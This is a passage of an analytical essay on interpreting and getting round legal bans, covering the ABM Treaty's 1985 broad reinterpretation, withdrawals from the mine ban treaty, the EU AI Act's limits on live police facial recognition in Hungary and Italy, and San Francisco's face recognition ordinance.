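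A tight definition does not always lead governments to withdraw from a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is just as hard to reinterpret, yet governments accused of breaking it have stayed in and denied the accusations. One reason for the difference may be that secrecy helps a government that uses poison, while a country trying to deter an invasion needs its enemy to know about its weapons. Delval and Rogers point out that announcing the possible use of mines is meant to discourage Russia. A secret stock would not have that effect, and a country that kept one openly while still in the mine ban treaty would have been admitting a breach.

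Leaving the treaty gives up much more than reading it narrowly, because a government that reinterpreted one term to allow a few mines would still accept the rest, including the bans on exports and on most production. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to make mines again, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. In October 2026 Estonia's parliament lifted its ban on transporting them, as Ukrinform reported in *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін* (2026).

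It is too early to measure how the withdrawals affect civilians. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The withdrawals cannot have caused that increase, because the earliest took effect four days before the year ended. The Baltic states say they would lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting broke out.

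Open withdrawal has so far damaged the ban less than a successful reinterpretation would have. The departing governments had to give notice and explain their reasons, and at least 22 members expressed deep concern. The treaty's terms have not changed for the 162 states that remain, whereas all of them could have used a narrower reading of "anti-personnel mine". The difference would shrink if many more states left, especially those that hold or make mines.

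Ukraine's suspension threatened the treaty more than the withdrawals did, even though Ukraine has a stronger claim to sympathy than any of the states that left. If members had a right to suspend the ban, any of them could use it in any war. Norwegian People's Aid said in *States Parties Affirm* that accepting the suspension would have opened a "back door" just when civilians most needed protection.

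## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: a ban reinterpreted after thirteen years

The states that left the mine ban in 2025 and 2026 did so openly. In 1985 the Reagan administration instead stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and announced that one of its main prohibitions did not cover the weapons the administration hoped to test.

The 1972 *Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty* between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each country deterred the other with its ability to retaliate, so a shield around one would have given the other a reason to build more missiles. The two governments therefore agreed not to defend their national territory, except for two small sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 (Koplow, 1989, *Constitutional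 Bait and Switch*).

### Three clauses on present and future systems

In Article V, each side promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The drafters included development and testing because a government that had fully tested a system might deploy it quickly, and perhaps secretly.

Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The definition describes what a system does and lists the hardware of 1972.

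On the day the treaty was signed, the heads of the two delegations initialled Agreed Statement D, along with other interpretations collected in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). Statement D covers future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If such systems were created, "specific limitations" on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement. The stated aim was to uphold the duty not to deploy ABM systems outside the permitted sites.

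Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate the treaty and later advised Reagan on arms control, explained the origin of Agreed Statement D in a memorandum of March 1987. The Americans had feared that new technologies would erode the treaty, Nitze wrote, but could not define devices whose nature they did not yet know. They tried to ban anything that could substitute for the three listed components, but failed, and the statement was the compromise.

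### The broad interpretation

In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. Its managers understood Article V to cover every technology and planned their experiments accordingly. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty authorised the development and testing of systems using new physical concepts, and restricted only their deployment.

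Abraham Sofaer, a former judge who had recently become the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case for reinterpreting the treaty. His argument from the text treated the list in Article II as a complete definition. On that reading, Article V bans only systems made of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars of the kind known in 1972. Agreed Statement D seemed to support him, since the two sides would hardly have needed a separate statement on lasers if Article V already covered them. The statement also refers to systems being "created", and both governments accepted that creating a system could include developing and testing it.

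Sofaer's other argument came from the negotiating record, the documents from the treaty talks. In *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* (1985), Nitze agreed that the Soviet delegation had resisted strict controls on futuristic systems and had only reluctantly accepted a limit on deploying them. Sofaer's supporters argued that if the Soviet Union had never agreed to a ban on testing, the United States should not be bound by one either.

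This reasoning had a precedent. Another agreement of 1972 restricted "heavy" missiles, and the United States announced a definition of the term that the Soviet Union refused to accept. The Soviet Union then deployed a missile that counted as heavy under the American definition. According to Koplow, American officials eventually conceded that this was not a violation.

Many of the administration's internal papers on the dispute became public in August 2025, in a volume that Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, describes. One of them, a briefing attached to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), compares the two readings. For a device that used other physical principles and could replace an interceptor, launcher or radar, they allowed the following:

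| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Only fixed, land-based devices | Any device |
| Testing | Only fixed, land-based devices at agreed ranges | Anywhere, including in space |
| Deployment | Fixed, land-based devices, after further agreement | Only after further agreement |

Under the narrow reading, engineers had to limit the abilities of any device they tested in space so that it clearly could not do the job of an ABM component. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complained to Reagan that a planned space experiment, Delta 181, would have to aim for a near miss, when he wanted it to try to hit a missile. He also proposed a first phase of defences that included 300 orbiting carriers, each armed with eight to ten small rockets. Deploying them would have broken the treaty under either reading, but the broad one would have allowed a president to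 see a full test before deciding whether to go beyond the treaty.

### The rules of interpretation and the case for the narrow reading

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to weigh such arguments. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the words in good faith and gives them their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the treaty's other articles and any agreement that all the parties made when concluding it, such as Agreed Statement D. The interpreter also takes account of later agreements about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that shows the parties agree on it.

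Article 32 lets an interpreter use the preparatory work, such as drafts and records of negotiations, as a supplementary means to confirm a treaty's meaning, or to determine it if the other evidence leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The United States never ratified the Convention, which does not apply to treaties made before it took effect in 1980. But lawyers generally regard these two articles as a statement of customary law.

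This order was awkward for Sofaer because his best evidence came from the negotiating record, so he first had to show that the text was unclear. In May 1987 he called it "ambiguous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

The text favours the narrow reading but does not completely settle the matter. The word "currently" suggests that the list in Article II could change. Agreed Statement D describes future devices as "ABM systems", and Article V bans testing ABM systems in space. The statement still has a purpose under the narrow reading, because Article III allows only interceptor missiles, launchers and radars at the permitted sites, and a government that wanted to install a laser there would need a new agreement.

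The broad reading also gave the phrase "ABM systems" two meanings. Sofaer, in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* (1987), accepted that Article I governed the deployment of any system, whatever its technology. Articles I and V both use the phrase, so on his view it included lasers in Article I but not in Article V. The treaty's purpose also counts against his reading, since full testing in space would have brought each side close to the national defences it had promised not to build.

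Later practice also supported the narrow reading. Joseph Biden and John Ritch point out in *The Treaty Power* (1989) that the Reagan administration's own reports to Congress had described the treaty in the traditional way. Biden was then a senator and a leading opponent of the reinterpretation, and Ritch worked for the Senate's foreign relations committee. The administration's internal papers support this point. In May 1985 the American member of the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for discussing compliance, had given an account of the rules on future devices that Reagan's staff feared could be "very damaging" to the new position.

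Weinberger replied that earlier practice was irrelevant because the new technologies had only become feasible in 1983 or 1984. His side could also point out that the Soviet Union had changed its position. Reagan's staff wrote that the Soviet Union now insisted on the narrow reading, though most people believed it had resisted that reading before SDI. This change makes it harder to prove that the two governments had shared one view since 1972. Still, by 1985 the Soviet Union was publicly defending the reading that the United States had urged it to accept.

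The negotiators' memories conflicted. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an early 1987 discussion between Nitze and John Rhinelander, the American delegation's former legal adviser. Rhinelander recalled an agreement that Article V covered both current and new technologies, but he had not looked at the documents for fifteen years. Nitze had reviewed them and disagreed. He said the Soviet delegate Viktor Karpov had spoken only of "future systems", which might have meant new systems using old technology. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, testified that lasers and particle beams were well-known concepts in 1972, which weakens the suggestion that nobody had thought about them.

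The Senate's 1972 hearings were clearer. Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, gave the narrow interpretation when senators asked him. Sofaer at first claimed that the hearings supported the broad reading, then withdrew the claim and blamed research by "young lawyers" on his staff.

Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the armed services committee, also examined the classified record and reported in March 1987 that Sofaer was wrong about both the negotiations and the Senate's proceedings. Nunn accepted that the negotiating record contained "some ambiguities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*, but under the Vienna rules an ambiguous record could not outweigh the text and later practice.

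Reading clauses in isolation could also help the Soviet Union. The United States accused it of violating the treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union relied on an exemption for radars that track objects in space. Nitze warned in 1985 that the American accusation depended on reading that exemption in light of the whole treaty, the method Sofaer's supporters rejected for Article V.

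### Wording for technology not yet invented

Even the broad reading did not clearly permit the test Weinberger most wanted, of a small rocket that would destroy a missile by hitting it. If the rocket counted as an ABM interceptor missile, Article V banned testing it in space. If it counted as another kind of missile, Article VI banned giving it the ability to stop ballistic missiles.

Pentagon lawyers argued that the rocket used "other physical principles" because it found its target by infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar. In his March 1987 memorandum, Nitze replied that the United States had been developing an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody at the time had called it exempt. He asked whether the Soviet Union could escape the limits on Galosh, its existing interceptor, by changing its final guidance, and he thought common sense ruled this out.

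The drafters had not said what "other physical principles" had to be other than. Some people thought the phrase meant principles not understood in 1972, while the administration took it to mean principles not used in the three listed components. In *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State* (1988), Sofaer reported that officials had taken conflicting positions on these rockets. The SDI office classed all of them as using other physical principles, but its director had testified that a ground-based version did not. Sofaer was undecided on whether the treaty allowed tests of the rocket in space.

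One alternative was a numerical threshold. The treaty's agreed statements already restricted phased-array radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. According to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested a similar threshold for the brightness of lasers. Developers could freely study lasers below it, but could test brighter ones outside the laboratory only on the ground. Engineers would have known exactly what they could do. But negotiators need to understand a technology before they can choose a quantity to measure, and in 1972 they could not have chosen one for space weapons. Weinberger opposed even discussing limits, on the grounds that negotiating them would eventually force the United States to ban something.

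In 1988 the two governments exchanged notes confirming that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, applied to missiles carrying weapons based on "either current or future technologies". This simpler wording put future weapons under the ban from the start, whereas Agreed Statement D left specific limits on future systems to later talks. Similar wording in 1972 would have removed Sofaer's main textual argument. The drafters probably left it out deliberately, because the Soviet Union had resisted strict controls on future systems. Agreed Statement D allowed the two sides to sign without resolving that disagreement.

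### Who could interpret the treaty

The treaty gave no outside body the power to decide what it meant. The two governments could discuss disputes in their Standing Consultative Commission, but neither could overrule the other. Congress was the main restraint on the American reinterpretation.

In October 1985 Reagan signed a directive, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), which called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one. At the February 1987 meeting, Weinberger urged Reagan to use the broad reading immediately and argued that the president, not Congress, interpreted treaties. Reagan asked why he could not "just do it" without going to Congress. His advisers warned that Congress could respond by cutting the programme's funds.

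Later that year Nunn and another Democratic senator, Carl Levin, amended the annual defence bill to block any SDI test allowed only under the broad reading. Congress could refuse to pay for the tests without having to persuade the administration that its interpretation was wrong.

The argument then turned to whether a president could depart from what an earlier administration had told the Senate. The Reagan administration maintained that such an explanation bound a president only if the Senate had "generally understood" it, "clearly intended" it and "relied upon" it when approving the treaty. Biden and Ritch objected that this would leave the least controversial points most open to reinterpretation, since senators seldom debate or record an understanding that everyone shares. The administration answered that if the Senate's understanding was stricter than the terms the other country had accepted,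 the United States would carry the heavier obligation. The dispute over heavy missiles suggests that this could happen in principle, but officials never identified a treaty where it had.

The Senate had a chance to respond when Reagan needed its consent to the INF Treaty. Nunn threatened to withhold his support unless the administration retreated on the ABM Treaty, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*. In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition that the United States interpret it according to the understanding the president and Senate shared at the time. A president could adopt a different interpretation only through a statute or a new agreement approved by the Senate. The condition formally applied only to the INF Treaty, but the Senate based it on the Constitution so that the principle would apply beyond that treaty.

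In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty was correct. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* reported that his administration considered Article V an obstacle to developing defences against smaller hostile states. The broad reading might have allowed some of the tests the administration wanted, but the United States would still have had to amend or leave the treaty to build a national missile defence.

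## The European Union's ban on live facial recognition by police

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has forbidden police to use live *remote biometric identification* in public places, with three exceptions. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by matching their faces or other bodily data against a database. European lawmakers had an easier subject than the ABM Treaty's negotiators because police forces were already trying out the technology, whereas the negotiators had to write rules for weapons that nobody had built.

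The ban restricts only the use of live facial recognition, so companies may still make and sell the software, and police may own it. Whether police may use it depends on the place, the purpose and the time between filming a face and identifying it. The timing has proved the hardest part to apply. In 2025 Hungary allowed police to match the faces of people at banned Pride marches, and in 2026 Italy's government drafted rules for storing the biometric data of passers-by in case a crime followed. Both raise the question of how long police must wait before identification no longer counts as live.

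### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Shortly before the announcement, 40 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*. The Commission's draft banned live identification by police except to find victims, prevent imminent threats and look for suspects. The exception for suspects covered crimes in 32 categories, taken from the EU's rules on cross-border arrest, if they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

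In June 2023 Parliament voted to delete all the exceptions. The governments of the member states, which negotiate together in the Council of the EU, wanted to keep them and add more. The final round of talks began on 6 December 2023. An official in the room told the journalism group Investigate Europe that the negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night of talks.

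The final text kept the exceptions but cut the list of crimes to 16 and raised the sentence threshold to four years. It also required an impact assessment and set a 24-hour limit on emergency use without approval. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic comparison of the drafts, notes that the final Act contained more bans than the Commission had proposed. The EU has since added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent. Parliament had voted for a full ban on live identification but got tighter exceptions instead.

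### What governments asked for

Investigate Europe analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The Commission's draft had exempted only military systems, but France wanted to exempt any authority acting for national security. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

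A year later France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary asked for a longer list of crimes, and several governments wanted to add dozens. Greece's ambassador demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones.

The governments lost the argument about crimes, but Greece got much of what it wanted because the Act's preamble says that prisons and border-control areas are not publicly accessible spaces. France got its exclusion in Article 2(3), which exempts systems used exclusively for national security, whether by a public body or a private company. A parliamentary source told Investigate Europe that the battle over this exclusion "was one of the toughest and we lost it".

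The exclusion matters more than adding another crime to the list would have, because police who rely on an exception have to obtain approval, register the system and notify regulators, while an intelligence service outside the Act need not do any of this. The governments had a legal argument for the exclusion, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

Investigate Europe warned that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations. That is harder because the AI Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for national security, so a camera network that police also use against ordinary crime does not qualify. The word narrows the exemption, whereas "sole object" in the 1899 gas declaration narrowed the ban itself. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, adds that under rulings of the EU's Court of Justice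 from 2020 and 2022, a government has to justify a claim of national security. But people may never find out that a security service has filmed them, and a court cannot review the claim unless someone challenges it.

### Four conditions that must all hold

The ban applies only to remote identification in real time, in a publicly accessible space, for law enforcement. If any of these conditions is missing, the system usually counts as "high-risk", which the Act allows subject to duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. The following examples come from the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025.

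| Missing condition | Example | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Remote identification | A passport gate compares a traveller's face with the passport photo | Data protection law |
| Real time | Police search recorded video after an incident at a concert | High-risk rules, with special rules for recorded material |
| Publicly accessible space | Police identify a suspect in an online chat room | High-risk rules |
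| Law-enforcement purpose | A supermarket looks for known shoplifters on its own behalf | High-risk rules and data protection law |

A system counts as remote if the people it scans do not take part. A camera on the wall of a metro station is remote, but a gate that scans the faces of passengers who use a biometric ticket is not. In one of the guidelines' examples, a visitor to a nuclear plant steps up to a camera. The system refuses him entry, then searches for his face on a watchlist of terrorists. The guidelines treat this search as outside the ban because he was taking part, although he had stepped forward only to be let in.

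The definition of a public space is broad enough to include shops, stadiums and concerts that charge for entry, whoever owns them. An airport's main hall is public, but passport control is not.

The law-enforcement condition leaves a way around the ban, because private companies are bound only when they act for the police. A shopping mall that uses live facial recognition to look for shoplifters is covered if the police asked it to, but not if it acts on its own initiative. Data protection law still limits the mall, and the Dutch data protection authority has stopped a supermarket from using live facial recognition against shoplifters.

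The European Commission also treats "use" as a separate condition. In one of its examples, police install cameras capable of live facial recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and bars popular with LGBT+ people. Installing the cameras does not break the ban, but using them to identify people indiscriminately would. The early treaties on gas had the same weakness, since they let armies stockpile gas they were forbidden to use. The weakness is worse with cameras, because police can switch from lawful to unlawful use by turning on a software feature, and people in the street would not be able to tell.

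Systems outside the ban currently face lighter rules than planned. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Italian AI Act decrees*, a post by the Italian software company noze. If the delay also covers the special rules on recorded material, which were due to start in August 2026, police who wait long enough before identifying someone will have few duties under the Act until December 2027.

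### The exceptions and their safeguards

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- finding victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing persons
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed crimes, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it

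The crimes for which police may use live facial recognition to find a suspect include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. Burglary is not on the list, so police may not scan a neighbourhood for a burglar even if witnesses have described him and the search lasts only a weekend.

Police can use an exception only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and a state can choose to allow none. The police then have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, they need approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, which has to limit the time, the area and the people sought. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law considers that disproportionate. After each use, the police must notify the data protection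 authority and the body that supervises AI products.

In an emergency, the police may start using live facial recognition without approval if they request it within 24 hours. Under the guidelines, the 24 hours run from the first comparison of a face. If the court or authority refuses, the police have to stop at once and delete everything they collected.

The governments' best argument for exceptions is that a full ban would sometimes protect nobody. The European Commission's examples of permitted use include searching for a kidnapper who is driving a child across the country, and for a man who has just killed twelve people at a Christmas market and boarded a train. Police could ask officers at every station to look out for the suspect's photograph, and software can do the same job faster. The Commission's preferred safeguard is that police look for a particular person. They may scan the entrances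 of a festival for a drug trafficker they have reason to expect there, but not for everyone with an outstanding warrant.

Some specialists think these requirements leave little room for the exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* argues that the overlapping requirements are designed to create an "extremely limited environment" for live identification. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that the exemptions would have little effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

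In *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas are less confident. They point out that the 16 crimes have no common European definition, so the same search may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. They also doubt that police can always name a "specifically targeted individual" when trying to prevent an attack. The guidelines confirm this difficulty, because they let police search for an unknown attacker by comparing faces with a database of a whole terrorist group. Outsiders will also find it hard to check how police use these systems, since the register of them is not public.

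The safeguards are strong against routine scanning of city streets, because each use would need a new approval and a named target. But they depend heavily on the independence of whoever gives the approval, and they do not apply to a system that falls outside the four conditions.

### How long a delay has to be

The easiest condition to avoid is "real time". The Act defines a real-time system as one that captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay", and the definition includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". Without the wording on short delays, a police force could have delayed each comparison by thirty seconds and claimed that its system was not live.

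The ban doesn't specify how long a "significant" or "short" delay is. The European Commission's guidelines say that each case needs its own assessment, but that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. A fixed limit, such as ten minutes, would have been easier to apply, but police could then have avoided the ban by designing a system with a slightly longer delay.

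The guideline gives different answers for the same equipment depending on where police use it. After a ten-minute delay, a metro passenger has gone, but a football supporter is still in her seat. A marcher is harder to classify because she has left the street corner where the camera filmed her but is still in the march, and the guidelines do not specify whether the "place" is the corner or the march. The words "at least" also make the test one-sided. Police can be fairly sure that their search is not live if people have probably left, but the search might also not be live when people are probably still there, since the delay might be significant for some other reason.

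Whether a person's departure is a sensible dividing line depends on the purpose of the ban. One concern in the Act's preamble is that officers can act on a live match immediately, with little chance to correct a mistake. This concern supports the dividing line, because officers cannot stop someone who has left. Another concern is that people who feel watched will stay away from protests. It makes little difference to them whether the police identify them during the march or the following week. Giannini and Tas argue that searches of recordings may even be more intrusive, since police have more material and more time.

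Police also gain a lot when a search is classed as using recorded rather than live images. They may ask for approval up to 48 hours after searching recorded material, without showing urgency, and they need no approval to make a first identification of a potential suspect. Several American cities avoided the problem by banning police facial recognition on both live and recorded images.

### Hungary's law on Pride marches

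On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament amended its laws on assemblies, minor offences and facial recognition within 24 hours and without public debate. The changes took effect on 15 April. According to *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, they effectively banned Pride marches by outlawing assemblies that depict or promote homosexuality. Taking part became an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine. Police could previously use facial recognition for an infraction only if it carried a jail sentence, but the amendments allowed it for all infractions, including jaywalking.

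The law provides for an "automatic comparison", which works as follows:

1. The police connect directly to the system of the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences and send it a still image, such as a frame from a video of a march.
2. The software converts the face into a biometric template, a mathematical description of its features.
3. It compares the template with a register made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, among other records.
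4. It returns codes for the five closest matches.
5. The police decide which match may be the suspect and request the photographs that correspond to the codes from government databases.

The standard procedure is slower, because two experts at the institute have to agree independently that the faces match.

The automatic comparison is clearly remote, and a march takes place in public. Hungary could argue that infractions are not criminal offences, so pursuing them is not law enforcement. EDRi persuasively responds that Hungarian data law treats infraction proceedings as law enforcement, and that European courts look at the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its national label. Organising a banned assembly is also a crime in Hungary, with a sentence of up to a year, and police looking for an organiser would film everyone else too.

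Whether the ban prohibits the procedure depends on the meaning of "real time". Article 5(1)(h) applies only if the procedure is live, in which case no exception permits it, because attending a march is not one of the 16 crimes.

EDRi argues that the procedure is live because an officer at a march can open a case on the spot, send a marcher's image and receive the closest matches before the marcher goes home. The law does not require the police to wait until the march is over. The Act's preamble says "near-live" material counts as real time, and the Commission's guidelines say the ban may cover an officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database.

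The opposing argument starts from the fact that the system does not scan a crowd but compares only still images that an officer decides to send. The Act's preamble describes retrospective identification as involving pictures or video "generated before the use of the system". The European Commission's guidelines also contain an example close to the Hungarian case. Police want to identify someone who organised a street protest without notifying the authorities, so they take video from city cameras and later compare it with photographs on social media. The Commission says that the Act does not prohibit this.

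The argument about still images relies on a literal reading of the preamble that would exempt even a live video feed, because a camera always creates an image before a computer compares it. EDRi is therefore probably right about a search that an officer makes during a march. Its conclusion that any use of the system under the Hungarian law breaks the ban is weaker, because police who go through their recordings a week later are not identifying anyone live. EDRi also acknowledges that its account of what the police do at marches rests on assumptions, and it has asked the police for the facts under Hungary's freedom of information law.

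Police use of facial recognition that falls outside the ban may still break other laws. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to identify him, and it objected to both live and retrospective use. The guidelines say it is questionable whether the search in their example would be strictly necessary, and they cite this ruling in a footnote to the example.

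No regulator could fine anyone for breaking the AI Act's bans until 2 August 2025, more than three months after Hungary's amendments took effect. In the meantime, people the police had identified could have gone to a national court. In September 2025, 31 digital rights groups singled out Hungary in an open letter to the Commission. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reported on the letter and described the Commission as unresponsive. The Future of Privacy Forum found in early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, that no authority had announced enforcement action under them. No court appears to have decided whether the Hungarian procedure counts as live facial recognition.

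### Italy's decree of August 2026

Italy's police had been trying to introduce live identification for years. In April 2021 the national data protection authority declared a system called SARI Real Time unlawful because it could amount to indiscriminate mass surveillance (Biometric Update, *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*). By June 2026 the police were using SARI only on recorded images (University of Oxford, *AI Justice Atlas*, 2026). IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet, describes another system at Rome's Olimpico stadium that could, after a crime, compare a suspect's face with every spectator's. The interior ministry suspended it in 2025 when the authority objected.

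On 10 June 2026 the Italian government approved a draft decree to give such systems a legal basis. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, said police would use biometric data only in "exceptional" cases, such as a terrorist threat or a search for a missing person or fugitive. "This won't be a Big Brother," he said, according to The Local's *Italy approves first rules on use of AI by police* (2026).

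The article on live identification largely repeated the AI Act's exceptions. The dispute was caused by a different article, Article 10. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that Article 10 let police collect the biometric data of everyone who passed through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and store it for seven days. If a crime took place, police could then search the data for a suspect.

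The government said that collecting data and recognising people were separate stages, and that biometric processing would happen only after an offence. This argument fits well with the AI Act's definition of a live system, in which capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. Police who collect data on Monday and compare it on Thursday are therefore outside the ban. The argument is weaker if the crime happens while the crowd is still there. If someone threw a flare at half-time and the police ran the comparison before the final whistle, most of the people they had filmed would still be in the stadium.

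Regardless of timing, the draft also risked breaching the AI Act's separate ban on databases of faces gathered indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, because a week's record of everyone who crossed a square looks much like such a database. The data protection authority thought the draft defined the places too broadly, and wanted the decree to say explicitly that police could analyse the data only after a crime.

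On 31 July a Commission spokesperson said that the EU did not want AI to monitor "people's daily movements" in public spaces and called this "a clear prohibition". The Italian cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August. The final version rules out a permanent biometric archive and requires police to delete images after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It gives the data protection authority a larger role. Police also need a prosecutor's authorisation to search recorded images, which the original draft did not require, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Real-time facial recognition*.

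These changes made the decree stricter without removing its main powers. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, writes that the basic structure of the facial recognition rules stayed the same. Besides the pressure from the Commission, the government also faced domestic pressure. Opposition parties had protested outside the prime minister's office, and two parties in the governing coalition had argued with each other over the decree for a week.

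Italy's article on live identification still has two weak points. The public prosecutor authorises preventive searches and searches for missing people, for up to fifteen days and then up to fifteen more. The Commission's guidelines cite a 2021 Court of Justice judgment that a prosecutor involved in an investigation is not independent of it. Italy can reply that its prosecutors belong to the judiciary, that a preventive search may come before any investigation, and that, as noze notes, a judge authorises live identification in criminal investigations. These arguments are plausible, but no court has ruled on them.

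The decree's other weak point is its rule on deletion. Police who run a live search without authorisation must delete the results, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* points out that the decree does not specify those other bases. The data protection authority had asked in July for the law to define them, but the government approved the decree without that change. The AI Act contains no such exception when a request for emergency approval fails, so a court could refuse to apply the Italian clause in that situation.

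Italy's rules on live facial recognition by police took effect on 30 September 2026, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026). A day later, McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) described this as a deployment. Police certainly gained the legal power to use the technology, but each live search still needs its own authorisation, and the fact that the rules are in force does not show that police have carried one out.

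The Commission had more influence in Italy than in Hungary partly because it could object to a draft. The Italian decree spent almost two months under review, and the government changed it within days of the Commission's warning, whereas Hungary's parliament left no time for one. The AI Act gives governments until 30 days after adopting rules on live identification to notify the Commission of them. The Commission's guidelines encourage, but do not require, governments to send a draft earlier. A government that regards its system as retrospective can argue that it does not have to notify the Commission at all.

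## Facial recognition bans in American cities

American cities that ban police facial recognition on both recorded and live images avoid the European dispute over delays. But a city's ban doesn't bind state intelligence centres or police in the next town, and most cities didn't restrict private camera owners either. These agencies and owners could all run searches that city police could not, and officers in cities with restrictions asked for or accepted the results.

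### San Francisco's ordinance and its employees' phones

In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own government from using facial recognition. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. The ban on information covers an officer who asks someone else to identify a face with the software.

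The word "department" covers almost every city official, board and commission. The district attorney and the sheriff are exempt when they investigate or prosecute, provided they certify in writing that they need a particular technology and either explain how the rules would obstruct their work or declare that explaining would itself obstruct it. Federally regulated facilities at the airport and port are also exempt. A department that receives a match by accident does not break the ban if it did not "request or solicit" the match and records it in an annual report. MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* pointed out that private companies remained free to use the technology.

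San Francisco's ban soon proved too broad. It defined face recognition as any automated process that helps to identify or verify a person by the face. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face fits that definition, so departments could not lawfully buy or keep one. The ordinance exempted staff phones from its general rules on surveillance technology, but not from the separate ban on face recognition. Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) noted that even cheaper phones and computers may come with the feature, and that Face ID works entirely on the device, while the ban mainly targeted surveillance.

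In December 2019, five months after the ban took effect, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors amended it. A city department may now have a device with built-in face recognition if it needs the device for other functions, did not buy it for that feature and cannot delete the feature. The department still may not use the feature, so employees must unlock city iPhones with a passcode.

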